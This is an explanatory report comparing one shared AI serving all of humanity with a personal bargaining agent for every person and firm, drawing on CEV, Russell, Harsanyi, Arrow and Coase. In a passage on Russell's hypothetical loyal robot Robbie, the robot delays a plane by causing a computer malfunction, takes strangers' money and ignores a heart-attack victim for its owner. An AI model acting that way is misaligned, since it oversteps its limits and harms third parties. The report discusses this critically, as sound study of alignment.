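# Representing humanity through many AI agents or through one

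## The two designs and the terms of the comparison

An AI agent is a software system that acts for someone by searching, buying, booking and negotiating. When agents' actions affect other people, their users' interests conflict. This report compares two designs for settling these conflicts. In one, every person and every firm has its own agent, and the agents bargain with one another. In the other, a single AI system acts for all of humanity and decides. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have defended both designs and various mixtures of them. They draw on bargaining theory, social choice (the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one ranking) and work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to pursue).

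Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay in favour of the first design, describes a dispute over a street, which is adapted here. A delivery firm's diesel truck uses a residential street where a child with asthma lives. Her mother has a personal agent, an AI system that acts for one person, and the firm has a corporate agent, which acts for one firm. The mother's agent posts a high price for driving past the house because of the fumes, but the firm never has to learn about the asthma. The firm's agent compares that price with the cost of a detour, and the firm either pays or sends the truck another way. If a neighbour in labour needs the quickest way to hospital, the agents on the street drop the price to zero for her.

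A shared AI, a single system that acts for all of humanity, would instead gather what it could about the child's health, the firm's costs and the customers waiting for parcels, weigh all of it by some rule, and route the truck. Money would change hands only if the rule required it, and no one could block the decision by refusing. The system would also take into account the people on the next street, who get the truck if it is rerouted and whose agents may have had no part in the deal between the mother and the firm. Both designs have to cope with private information, which one party knows and others cannot check. Only the mother knows how bad the fumes are for her daughter, and she has a reason to exaggerate whether she is naming a price to the firm or petitioning the shared AI.

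### Delegation

Economists call the party who hands over a task the principal and the party who carries it out the agent. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, point out that delegation is only worthwhile if the agent has some discretion. An agent who must ask before every step cannot use her better knowledge or her spare time. But the same discretion causes harm when her goals differ from the principal's. A human agent has interests of her own, so the principal has to work around them with pay and supervision. The designer of an AI system chooses its goals, which sounds easier, but LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, holds that nobody can specify them completely and correctly. An agent is loyal if it pursues its own principal's interests, and other people's only where the principal cares about them. The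 child on the street depends on that exception. Her mother's agent guards her lungs because her mother cares about them.

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, classify delegation by how many people delegate and how many AI systems receive the task, with the people listed first. The mother and her agent are an example of single/single delegation. The firm's delegation is single/multi if it runs one system for routes, another for prices and a third for complaints. A shared AI is multi/single delegation on the largest possible scale, and the street full of bargaining agents is multi/multi.

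It is not always clear how many stakeholders or AI systems there are. Critch and Krueger count an institution as one stakeholder if it is organised well enough internally that an AI system could treat it as one person, but they leave open when that condition holds. The delivery firm's drivers, managers and shareholders may want quite different things from its corporate agent, in which case there is a multi/single problem within the firm, even though it looked like a single principal. The number of AI systems also depends on viewpoint, since many interacting systems can be viewed as one composite system.

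On their account, successful delegation requires that people can understand what a system will do, instruct it, and regain control when understanding and instruction fail. It is clear who needs these abilities in the mother's case, but less so with a shared AI, where someone has to decide whose instruction prevails when two conflict and who may switch the system off.

Critch and Krueger argue that the simple case, in which one person or institution delegates to one AI system, will not last. Their "multiplicity thesis" holds that soon after such delegation becomes effective with a powerful system, there will be incentives to add more people and more systems. Outsiders will want a share of control, and the creators may disagree about how to use the system. Either way, one system then serves several people. The number of systems also grows, because the creators can make money by selling copies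 and rival groups will want to build their own versions. The thesis concerns incentives and does not predict which of the two designs will prevail. Demands for shared control favour a shared AI, while the sale of copies favours an agent for everyone.

Critch speaks of "multi/multi delegation" and avoids the phrase "multi/multi alignment" because "alignment" becomes ambiguous when there are many people and many systems. In a post on research areas, Critch uses "AI alignment" in its usual technical sense of getting a system to do, or try to do, what a person or institution wants. Critch and Krueger observe that it is unclear what alignment with several stakeholders would be, and whether a set of systems is aligned when each one serves its own stakeholder or only when the set as a whole behaves well. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations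 for Human Existential Safety*, he calls the concept "confusing at multi-stakeholder scales", though still critical to think about.

He gives an example in a passage of the interview that also appears in *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*. Many people have many AI systems, and some of the people grow rich very fast while others grow poor very fast. On whether the systems are aligned with the humans, he says "It's aligned for some of them" and expects a long debate about the rest. He avoids that debate by asking instead whether the technology led to human extinction. That works for someone studying extinction, but anyone comparing two ways of representing humanity has to have the debate, because the people who grew poor are part of humanity.

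### Direct and social alignment

Korinek and Balwit distinguish two kinds of alignment. *Direct alignment* means that an AI system pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of its effects on third parties. *Social alignment* means that its goals are consistent with the broader goals of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone the system affects. A loyal agent is directly aligned, but not necessarily socially aligned.

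In one of their examples, Mark builds a recommendation model to keep people engaged on a social network, and the model makes its users more politically polarised. The example has two versions, which differ only in whether Mark minds the polarisation. In the first, he is dismayed, and direct alignment has failed because he gave the model too narrow a goal. In the second, he finds out and changes nothing. The system is doing what its operator wants, and the failure is a social one.

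The gap between direct and social alignment consists of externalities, which Korinek and Balwit define as effects on others that come without their agreement and without compensation from whoever benefits. This definition suggests two ways of closing the gap, which correspond to the two designs. The first is that the people affected could get agents of their own, so that the truck comes past only by agreement and for a fee. If the mother has agreed to the fumes and been paid for them, they are no longer an externality in this sense, even if her daughter still breathes some of them. The second is that society as a whole could become the operator, so that no one affected is a third party.

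Korinek and Balwit describe the second route as an idealised benchmark, in which society has a complete ranking of all the choices an AI system might face and builds, runs and fully controls the system itself. Social alignment then reduces to direct alignment, with society as the operator. They do not think anyone can reach this benchmark, and the ranking is the main obstacle. Suppose three residents are choosing among three policies for the street: ban the truck, charge it, or let it through free. One resident prefers the ban, then the charge, then free passage. Another prefers the charge, then free passage, then the ban. The third prefers free passage, then the ban, then the charge, because he thinks neighbours should not sell air. In pairwise votes the ban beats the charge, the charge beats free passage, and free passage beats the ban, each by two to one. Majority voting therefore gives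 an AI system no consistent ranking to follow. Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. In 1950 Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for turning individual rankings into a social one can meet a short list of conditions and always produce a consistent ranking, unless it lets one person dictate.

Korinek and Balwit reply that a socially aligned system should respect only the rankings on which all or nearly all people agree. People may agree, for example, that A is better than both B and C but disagree about how B and C compare. Where people disagree, society may leave the choice free. A firm that wins customers with a better AI system badly hurts its rivals, yet most societies accept this as long as the firm obeys the law and consumers gain. Other disagreements remain contentious and have to be settled through politics. Korinek and Balwit acknowledge that larger groups agree on less, so their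 reply weakens as the group grows. Humanity is the largest group, so a shared AI that acted only on general agreement would have the fewest instructions and the most left to decide.

### Three meanings of "representing humanity"

Saying that an AI system represents humanity can be a claim about results, meaning that the system brings about the outcome that is best for aggregate human interests, the interests of all people taken together under a stated rule. Such a rule, called a social welfare function, turns everyone's levels of welfare into one ranking of outcomes. The utilitarian function adds up welfare with equal weight for each person. The maximin function, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, ranks outcomes by the welfare of whoever is worst off. The two can give different answers in the street example. If thousands of customers each gain a little from faster parcels, the utilitarian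 sum may favour the truck, while maximin favours the child if she is the worst off of those concerned. "Best for humanity" therefore has no definite meaning until somebody has chosen a function, and Korinek and Balwit warn that imposing a bad one does harm even with the best intentions. They add that the functions in common use score consequences and may leave out other things people care about, such as duties.

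A second meaning asks for an outcome that is Pareto-optimal and fairly divided. An outcome is Pareto-optimal when no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. CORE Econ's textbook unit *Market successes and failures* describes banana plantations whose production harms fishermen. If the fishermen pay the owners to grow fewer bananas, both sides can end up better off, so the starting point was not Pareto-optimal. We can see this without comparing a fisherman's welfare with a plantation owner's, but we need that comparison to decide which division is fair, because many different payments would leave both sides better off.

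The third meaning is procedural, and holds that people are represented when they accept the way of deciding as their own. A voter whose party lost can still regard the government as hers, while a system she never accepted may not represent her at all, even when it makes an excellent decision. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) take a similar view in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They reject the idea that an AI system serving several people should maximise some aggregate of their preferences, and want many systems, each bound by standards that fit its role and that all the relevant stakeholders have negotiated and agreed. LaCroix likewise emphasises institutions through which affected communities can contest what a system does. Even Korinek and Balwit, who work mostly with outcomes, recognise that procedure matters. They write that a perfect altruist running an AI system would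 achieve social alignment until his picture of society's preferences drifted from the real ones. He would then be a dictator, and without a democratic process nothing would correct him.

Positions in this debate often answer different questions. Some people argue that one well-informed system would choose better outcomes than haggling agents, which is a claim about welfare. Others argue that a deal should leave nobody worse off than they would be without it, which is a condition on bargains. Still others argue that people must be able to dismiss whatever decides for them, which is a requirement about procedure. All three could be right, and none of these standards applies to only one design. A shared AI could work out the deal that fair bargaining would have produced and impose it, and an electorate could vote for either arrangement.

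### The bargaining problem

In bargaining theory, the feasible set contains every outcome the parties could bring about together. One of these outcomes is the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they reach no deal. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one outcome from the feasible set, given the disagreement point.

Suppose the firm has the right to drive on the street. In this made-up example, sending the truck by another route costs the firm £4 a day, and getting rid of the fumes is worth £6 a day to the household. Keeping the truck away only during school hours costs the firm £2 a day and is worth £2.50 a day to the household.

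| Outcome | Household's gain per day | Firm's gain per day | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal, truck uses the street | £0 | £0 | Disagreement point |
| Truck avoids school hours, household pays £2.25 | £0.25 | £0.25 | Better than no deal for both, but not Pareto-optimal |
| Truck takes the detour, household pays £5 | £1 | £1 | Pareto-optimal, gain split equally |
| Truck takes the detour, household pays £4.10 | £1.90 | £0.10 | Pareto-optimal, gain split unequally |
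| Truck takes the detour, household pays nothing | £6 | −£4 | Pareto-optimal, but the firm would refuse |

Splitting the gain equally gives the £5 payment, and in a case this simple so does John Nash's bargaining solution, the best known. The free detour also violates voluntary participation, the condition that no party can be made to accept a deal that leaves it worse off than no deal. Agents that bargain must respect this condition if their principals are free to refuse a deal. A shared AI does not have to, so it could order the free detour if its welfare function ranked that option highest.

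The total gain from the detour is £2 a day. If the transaction costs of finding each other, negotiating and enforcing the deal exceed that, the two sides will not make the deal and the truck will keep coming. Private information can also prevent a deal. Hoping for a low price, the household may claim that clean air is worth only £3 to it, and a firm that believes this has no reason to keep negotiating.

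Everything in the table also depends on the firm having the right to drive there. If the household has a right to clean air instead, the disagreement point becomes the detour. The firm would pay at most £4 to use the street and the household wants at least £6, so they make no deal and the truck goes round, as it did under the £5 bargain. But the household is £5 a day richer than under that bargain, and the firm is £5 poorer. Wealth can also change the route. When the firm holds the right, a household with only £3 a day to spare cannot buy the detour. Krier accepts this and calls the initial allocation of rights a constitutional choice, which the agents cannot make by bargaining.

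The table also includes only two parties, the household and the firm. If the detour costs the residents of the next street £3 a day in fumes and noise, the household and the firm still gain £2 between them from their deal, but the three parties together lose £1.

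## The case for one AI that serves all of humanity

The basic argument for a single shared AI is that it could add up everyone's gains and losses. Suppose a truck detour would benefit a household and a firm, but harm people on the next street by more than the two gain. Agents loyal only to the household and the firm would have no reason to call off the detour, whereas a shared AI that counted everyone would leave the truck on its old route. It is hard, though, to say what the system should add up and who gets to decide.

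### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) asked what task people should give a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and decides to ask for box A because he wrongly guesses that the diamond is there. His "volition" is for box B, which he would ask for if he knew it held the diamond. Extrapolating a volition means working out what someone would want after corrections of this kind. A superintelligence would do this using a detailed model of the person's mind.

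Under this proposal, the system should act on the coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) of humankind. This is roughly what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together, to the extent that their wishes agree. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. Fred's real motive is hatred, though he believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill. The system would leave the killing out of Fred's volition because he would reject it if he hated less. The definition includes growing up together because people form their views in company, which a model of Fred thinking alone would miss.

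This seems to permit interference that Yudkowsky would not allow from a human helper. Between friends, he writes, Fred's considered refusal is final, because people are bad at extrapolating each other's wishes and too fond of meddling for someone else's good. He thinks a superintelligence needs different precautions. It should discount a wish that it cannot predict reliably, that contradicts itself, or that the present-day person could not understand even after an explanation. If humanity's volition as a whole proves too chaotic to extrapolate, the system should call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

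Where people's wishes conflict, the system considers how strong and clear each wish is, as well as how many people hold it. A weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Preventing something should also take less agreement than bringing it about. On the street, thousands of customers who mildly want faster parcels could lose to a few parents who fear for their children's lungs. A later statement of the idea, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, adds that the system should leave alone whatever people do not agree on. Nearly everyone would want the AI to keep them alive, but they would still disagree about pizza toppings, so it should protect their lives and let them choose their own pizza. If two people want different juices and the AI can fetch only one carton, it should look for a juice both like. Failing that,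 it should toss a coin to choose one of them, then pick a juice that person likes and the other doesn't mind.

By his own account, Yudkowsky revised part of this in two days, and he left the old version in the paper. He came to regard the rules about strength and agreement as guesses about what would make a nice place to live. CEV is only an "initial dynamic", a process that first works out what process humanity would want to replace it. The replacement might be a legislature or a constitution, and it need not involve an AI. CEV is therefore less of a commitment to a shared AI than it first appears. If extrapolated humanity wanted every person to have their own agent, the system would arrange that and give up its role.

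Yudkowsky argues for consulting everyone, not only the programmers, because programmers are ordinary people with no claim to more than one vote each, and their morals may be as faulty as those of earlier centuries look today. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence and sincerely fear getting it wrong. Neither he nor they would accept advice to adopt the other's morals, but both could accept advice to look past their present beliefs and include the whole world. A project that followed this advice would also give other people less reason to fight over who builds the system.

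Arbital makes the same point with two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would want an AI programmed with the other's figure or with one in between, but they could still agree to program in the methods scientists use to answer such questions. Arbital concedes that such agreement is easier before the AI has produced an answer.

The obvious alternative is an AI that gives each person's extrapolated volition its own sphere. Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may end up with this arrangement, but he would not start with it because he thinks it cannot be reversed. A collective process allows a later switch to an individual one, but an individual process has no way to rewrite the rules by which the separate volitions interact, so the programmers would have to get those rules permanently right on the first attempt. This is a strong argument against building fixed rules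 into a superintelligence that nobody can later correct. It is much weaker against personal agents in today's world, because parliaments and courts can still change the rules.

### Loyal robots and impartial robots

In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) explores the choice through a household robot called Robbie and his owner, Harriet. In one version, Robbie is loyal to Harriet. When her anniversary dinner clashes with a meeting with the secretary-general, he delays the secretary-general's plane by causing a computer malfunction. Robbie would never do this if Harriet cared about the passengers, but if she doesn't, he has no reason to stop at delaying planes and may start taking money from strangers' bank accounts.

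Strict liability would make Harriet pay for whatever harm Robbie does, just as a dog's owner pays when the dog bites a child, but Russell argues that this would mainly give Robbie a reason not to get caught. Much of the harm would also be legal. For example, Robbie pushes into the checkout queue whenever he can, and he walks past a man having a heart attack because Harriet's ice cream is melting. People mostly don't exploit such loopholes, because they have some moral sense or lack the ingenuity to find them. Millions of clever robots would find them all, and legislators would have to pass hundreds of new laws a day to keep up. Russell concludes that loyal AI will be hard to make work unless it also considers other people's preferences.

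The economist Robin Hanson disputes this in his review *Russell's Human Compatible*. He thinks Russell pictures a world in which only Harriet has such a robot. If nearly everyone has one, he argues, the other robots will watch for cheating and coordinate to discourage it, and clever robot servants will cause no more trouble than clever human ones. He also points out that giving Harriet's interests any extra weight could still lead Robbie to steal for her. His main reply works best for theft and queue-jumping, because the victim's robot can object. It is weaker for the man having the heart attack, because Robbie breaks no rule by walking past. It also depends on the victims owning robots about as good as Harriet's.

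In the other version, Robbie gives everyone's preferences equal weight. Harriet comes home tired and hungry, and Robbie tells her to make her own dinner because people in Somalia need him more. Russell calls this the Somalia problem. Nobody would buy such a robot, so no firm would make one and humanity would not benefit from the idea. He suggests that Robbie should have some loyalty to Harriet, perhaps in proportion to what she paid, and that society might compensate her when it wants Robbie to help others. The robots would probably coordinate so that they did not all go to Somalia at once. He also thinks a new kind of economic relationship might have to emerge, but he does not say what it would be.

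Russell writes about billions of robots with owners and does not propose a single system. A shared AI avoids the Somalia problem in its original form because no individual owner has to buy it. But somebody has to pay for it, and most of its effort would go to people outside the rich countries best able to pay. Taxpayers already fund services that mainly benefit other people, but rarely on this scale or across borders.

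### Harsanyi's theorem

An impartial system needs a rule for combining people's interests. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that under fairly mild conditions the rule has to be a weighted sum. He starts from people who have consistent preferences over gambles as well as over certain outcomes. Economists can then describe each person as maximising the expected value of a number called utility. Harsanyi assumes that whoever acts for the group is consistent in the same sense, and that when every member of the group is indifferent between two options, so is the group's representative. It follows that the representative must rank outcomes by

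W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

where U₁ is the first person's utility, w₁ is the weight on it, and so on for everyone in the group.

The indifference condition means that W can depend only on the list of individual utilities. If a gamble gives one of two outcomes with equal chances, each person's utility for it lies halfway between their utilities for the two outcomes, and W must lie halfway too. The same holds for any other odds. Only a weighted sum behaves like this, apart from an added constant that doesn't affect the ranking. If the representative must also favour any change that helps someone and hurts no one, every weight is positive.

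The three residents whose votes formed a cycle, here named Ana, Ben and Cem, can serve as an example with these invented utilities.

| Policy | Ana | Ben | Cem | Sum with equal weights | Sum with Cem weighted four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban the truck | 10 | 0 | 2 | 12 | 18 |
| Charge the truck | 6 | 10 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Let it through free | 0 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 21 |

Ana's 6 means she is indifferent between the charge and a gamble with a 60% chance of the ban and a 40% chance of free passage. With equal weights, the charge ranks first and free passage last. Counting Cem four times as much reverses the ranking. The theorem determines the form of the rule but not the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that an impersonal representative should weight everyone equally.

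Equal weights do not determine the result, however, until the utilities are on a common scale. If Cem's utilities were 0, 8 and 16 instead of 0, 2 and 4, he would make the same choices, because the ban would still lie halfway between his best and worst outcomes. But the change would affect the sum as much as giving him four times the weight. Russell gives the example of a woman who will give up one lollipop to avoid one pinprick. She would behave the same way whether both mattered to her a little or a thousand times as much.

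People sometimes use the theorem to argue that nobody can reasonably refuse the weighted sum. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies it to an AI that acts for everyone, and argues that any other rule can lead the AI to a choice that is worse for every person. Suppose an AI can either give three people 2 units of welfare each, or draw lots and give 9 to the winner and nothing to the others. The draw is worth 3 units to each person on average, so all three prefer it. An AI that ranks outcomes by the welfare of the worst-off person scores every possible result of the draw at zero, so it gives each person 2 units against their wishes.

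Whether that counts decisively against the worst-off rule depends on whether people's wishes matter most before or after the draw. All three want the draw beforehand, but two of them end up with nothing. The assumption that a group should treat gambles as an individual does is also open to doubt. If two children are equally ill and there is one dose of medicine, a system that maximises the sum rates tossing a coin and giving the dose to the child whose name comes first alphabetically as equally good. Many people think the coin toss is fairer, which requires them to reject one of Harsanyi's premises.

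Russell points out that the theorem also requires everyone to start with the same beliefs about the world, an assumption Harsanyi left unstated. In his example, Alice is sure it will rain and wants to go to the cinema, while Bob is sure it will be sunny and wants to go to the beach. Both are happy if Robbie promises the cinema in case of rain and the beach in case of sun, since each expects to get their choice. But this promise gives more weight to whoever turns out to be right. If Alice put the chance of rain at 90% and Bob put it at 10%, then once it rains, Alice's preferences count nine times as much as Bob's. Slides for a talk by Russell (2019) credit this result to Critch, Russell and Desai.

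People who grew up with bad schools or propaganda would steadily lose influence, which is an uncomfortable result for a system meant to serve everyone. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) reduces this problem by basing decisions on what people would want if they all knew more, though they might still interpret the same evidence differently.

### Arrow's theorem and the comparison of utilities

Arrow's theorem seems to show that no rule can combine everyone's preferences into a ranking for one AI to follow. It proves that when there are three or more options, no rule can meet four conditions together. The rule must produce a consistent social ranking whatever rankings people have. It must rank A above B whenever everyone does. Its ranking of A and B must depend only on how people rank those two. No single person may dictate the result.

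Arrow's rule uses only people's rankings, while Harsanyi's sum also uses how much each person gains or loses. In a pairwise vote, Ana and Cem outvote Ben, so the ban beats the charge. In the equal-weight sum, when the ban is replaced by the charge, Ana loses 4, Cem loses 2 and Ben gains 10, so the charge wins and the circle disappears. Arrow's theorem does not apply if we accept such comparisons between people. Arrow rejected them, writing that comparing different people's utilities "has no meaning". The economist William Stanley Jevons had argued in 1871 that one mind might be a thousand times more sensitive than another without anyone being able to tell.

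Russell is less pessimistic. If Alice and Bob smack their lips over a lollipop and their brains respond in the same way, he finds it odd to insist that one enjoys it a thousand times more. Time could serve as a rough common unit, because everyone has about the same amount of it. For example, one could ask how many extra minutes in an airport lounge a person would accept to avoid a pinprick. He suspects that people's scales differ, though usually not by very large factors, and that machines could start with broad estimates and improve them by observation.

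Inexact comparisons can still be useful. In the table, the charge ranks first as long as Cem's weight is below 2.75, so a system that estimated his scale to within a factor of two could still choose. Closer cases would still require guesswork.

Better measurement might even strengthen one old objection. The philosopher Robert Nozick described a "utility monster", whose pleasures and pains are so intense that adding up everyone's wellbeing always favours giving him more. Russell does not think it enough to reply that no such person exists, since humans are in a sense utility monsters compared with rats. He mentions the option of treating everyone as having the same scale of pleasure and pain, even if they don't. That would protect ordinary people from the monster, but it is a decision about fairness that measuring pleasure could not settle.

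### What a single system could offer

If someone can solve these problems well enough, a shared AI has advantages over bargaining. Because it has no other agent to bargain with, it avoids bluffs, threats and failed negotiations. Its choice of route also need not depend on who first held the right to the street or who can pay. A system maximising the sum would order the detour even for a household too poor to buy it, provided this left nobody on another street worse off.

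A single AI could also give weight to people who cannot bargain or instruct an agent, such as infants and people with advanced dementia. Yudkowsky doubts that working from their own minds alone would serve them well. A six-month-old has no wish to become an adult. The plan for it to grow up exists in its genes and its parents, so an AI that extrapolated only the infant's volition might turn it into something no parent would recognise. Yudkowsky thinks the wider population should have a say in such cases, but admits that people in a later age might find this oppressive.

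Future people are harder to include. CEV extrapolates only people alive now, so later generations count only to the extent that the living would care about them. A sum over everyone who will ever live counts them directly, but then the system must compare populations of different sizes. Russell recalls the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that if it is always better to have twice as many people who are very slightly less happy, then repeating the step leads to a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. Russell does not claim to have an answer, but he expects the question to come up in practice, because governments will ask AI systems for climate plans and some plans will affect how many people are born.

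Public goods, which people enjoy whether or not they pay for them, are the clearest case for a single system. Suppose an air filter at the delivery depot costs £2,000 a day and is worth £3 a day to each of 1,000 households. Every household gains if each pays £2, but a household gains more if the others pay and it doesn't. Personal agents loyal to their households would have the same incentive not to pay. A shared AI could buy the filter and divide the bill, but it would first have to learn how much the filter is worth to each household, which people may misreport.

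### Whether preferences are the right thing to add up

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to summing preferences at all. They argue that a preference leaves out most of what is in a value. Ana's 10 for the ban could come from fear for a child or from a grudge against the driver, and both count the same in the sum. Some values may also be impossible to put on one scale, so a person torn between them would have no utility number to report. And expected utility theory explains how to pursue a set of preferences consistently, but not which preferences deserve to be pursued.

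CEV answers part of this because it examines the preference behind the number. If Ana would be ashamed of the grudge, extrapolation removes it. Arbital argues that people can still be helped when their preferences can't be ranked consistently. Its example is someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could let her choose among all three at once, or leave the toppings to her and make sure that nothing is poisonous. Harsanyi proposed ignoring the preferences of people who actively want others to suffer.

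Even kind preferences cause problems when they are added together. In a simple model of Russell's, Alice's utility is her own well-being plus a caring factor times Bob's well-being, and Bob's utility has the same form. If Bob's caring factor is 0.5 and Alice's is 0, the total is 1.5 times Alice's well-being plus Bob's well-being. A robot that maximises this total will favour Alice because Bob cares about her and she does not care about him. Russell remarks that this seems less outrageous if Alice is Bob's newborn daughter. Counting only each person's own well-being would avoid the problem, but the system would then override what Bob wants.

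In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) still listed three open problems: evil preferences, the wish to have more than one's neighbours, and the comparison of preferences between people. Defenders of aggregation have good answers to the crude version of the objection, but those answers are judgements about which wishes should count, and such judgements cannot be derived by adding up preferences.

### One model trained on many people's feedback

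A general-purpose chatbot already serves many people with conflicting wishes. To train one on human feedback, developers typically show raters pairs of answers and fit a reward model to predict which answer a rater will pick. They then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If they pool the choices of all the raters, the reward model aggregates the raters' preferences, but not by Harsanyi's rule.

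Suppose 60 raters prefer answer A by 3 units of utility and 40 prefer answer B by 6 units. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the standard statistical model of such choices, a rater who prefers one answer by d units picks it with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), which is about 95% for the first group and 99.8% for the second. Around 57% of the pooled choices therefore favour A, and the reward model scores A higher, even though B has more total utility, 240 to 180. The second group's preference is twice as strong, but this hardly shows in the data because raters with a 3-unit preference already pick their favoured answer nearly every time.

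Pooling preferences also removes the information about who wanted what. The 60 may be meat-eaters and the 40 vegetarians, in which case the best system would give each group its own recipes. Russell's robots are meant to do this. A robot that belongs to a vegetarian household cooks without meat for that household, but cooks meat for neighbours who borrow it. In principle, machines could learn a separate model of preferences for each of eight billion people.

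Developers could move in that direction by recording each rater's group and fitting a separate reward model for each group. Separate models are enough for recipes, because one person's dinner doesn't affect the neighbours. But the neighbours share one street and one truck route, so the system still needs a rule for combining the models in that case.

### Who sets the rule

Somebody has to choose that rule, and small technical choices can matter enormously, as in an example that Arbital credits to Thomas Cederborg. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that representatives of different moral views should bargain in a kind of parliament. In his original version, if they failed to agree, a lottery would decide which of them became dictator. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1 and getting nothing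 is worth 0, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to anyone else. The other 99% would therefore accept a deal that gave them nothing, and the 1% could demand all the world's resources. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts that this rules out the lottery as a starting point, and adds that people of ordinary human intelligence probably should not try to implement CEV at all.

Yudkowsky never claimed that programmers could stay neutral. He writes that handing the decision to humanity is itself a decision, and so is choosing how to extrapolate. He also accepts that 80% of extrapolated humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He refuses to rule this out with a bill of rights because he thinks that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

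His main safeguard is a "Last Judge", someone tolerant and broad-minded who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. The programmers may abandon the project, but they may not adjust the result to suit themselves. These rules limit what a self-serving programmer could do, provided that the programmers follow them and nobody else seizes the system. Arbital calls CEV far too difficult for any project's first advanced AI, and suggests that everyone inside a project might accept it as the target for their second.

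This is still not enough for people who think representation requires consent. Yudkowsky writes that CEV has no moral authority and that nobody need change their opinions to match it. But he also guesses that it would harm people if the system argued with them or showed its reasoning, because they should work out their own philosophies. People would then have little information to use in contesting a decision. He expects direct voting to take over as people become wise enough for their votes to match their volitions. Until then, the last person with a veto is the Judge, who loses it when the system starts.

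## The case for an agent for every person and firm

Under coherent extrapolated volition, a resident who dislikes the shared AI's route for the truck cannot dismiss or overrule the AI. Supporters of personal agents would leave the choice with her and give her an agent good enough to act on it. Krier makes the fullest case for this in a 2025 essay, which he wrote in a personal capacity while leading a policy team at Google DeepMind. He argues that no central decision-maker can know enough to decide well, and that the people affected could often settle their conflicts by bargaining. The effort and expense of bargaining have stopped them so far, and he expects AI agents to remove most of both.

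### Dispersed knowledge and cheap bargains

Krier starts from the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that no planner can have the knowledge a society depends on, because it is scattered among people who know their own time and place. People cannot write much of it down in advance and reveal it only through their choices. For example, one family will pay more to live near a grandmother and another to live on the bus route to a clinic, but planners would not know either family's reason.

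Krier thinks people who imagine advanced AI as one all-knowing system repeat the mistake Hayek saw in central planning. But a shared AI with a detailed model of every person would know far more than a planning office. The agents Krier proposes would learn people's preferences through long conversations and pass them on as prices, and they could send the same information to one system if people allowed it. Hayek's argument is therefore weaker against a shared AI than it was against planners who collected information on paper forms.

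People often don't have a settled preference until they face a choice. *Hayek Had One Agent in Mind*, Knowledge Problem's response to the economics of AI agents, argues that people who delegate discover what they want by seeing results, and then revise their instructions. This counts against any system that asks once and then decides for good. It also means that a personal agent has to keep checking back, and that specifying and monitoring its task take most of the effort once search and negotiation are easy.

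The idea of settling conflicts by bargaining comes from Ronald Coase. Under the Coase theorem, if bargaining costs nothing and everyone knows who holds which right, the parties will agree on whatever arrangement is worth most to them in total. Who holds the right at the start determines who pays whom. In the truck example, the detour cost the firm £4 and the fumes cost the household £6, so the truck took the detour regardless of who held the right.

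Suppose the detour costs £9 instead. If the firm has the right to use the street, the household will offer at most £6 to keep the truck away, so the truck keeps coming. If the household has a right to clean air, the firm pays it between £6 and £9, and the truck still comes. Krier accepts that such deals leave some pollution in place. A household that takes £7 for fumes that cost it £6 is better off than with clean air.

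Economists have an influential argument for regulation instead. Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1986 that externalities are the norm because information is imperfect and many markets do not exist. Krier accepts the finding but denies that the state must therefore manage each conflict. He points to Elinor Ostrom's work on communities that govern their own fisheries and forests by local rules.

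Krier argues that private deals are rare, despite their appeal, because of transaction costs. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), the plan for a British government research programme, gives the example that nobody is going to draft a contract over £0.02 of pollution. Councils therefore close a street to all vehicles or leave it open to all of them. Krier saw this in London, where his neighbourhood banned through traffic at certain times, which annoyed taxi drivers and local merchants. Under his scheme, a taxi could pay to drive through.

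An agent can cut these costs because it doesn't get tired, can deal with many others at once and already knows what its principal will tolerate. It might know that she accepts loud music on Saturday but not on Sunday, or would share a car if that added less than ten minutes to her journey. Krier suggests that legal work costing $10,000 today might cost pennies in computing. This is a guess, but the argument requires only that bargaining cost less than the gains from settling street disputes, which are often small.

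### The clean-air fee and the factory

Krier's clean-air fee assumes that the residents start with the right to clean air. In an invented example, the mother's agent asks for £6.50 each time the truck passes, and the agents of ten neighbours ask for 25p each, for a total of £9. On an ordinary morning the detour costs the firm £4, so its agent sends the truck round and pays no fee. When a burst water main closes the other road, the shortest remaining detour costs £12, so the firm's agent agrees to pay the £9.

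A third party holds the money in escrow until both sides have done their part, then pays each household its share once the truck's location record confirms the trip. Krier expects escrow and reputation records to deal with most defaults, and a court with the rest. A council rule would have treated the two mornings alike.

In another example, a factory's owner wants to increase its emissions near 10,000 residents. Each resident has too little at stake to hire a lawyer and would rather somebody else organised the others. Their agents form a coalition almost instantly and declare a non-negotiable collective price for accepting the pollution.

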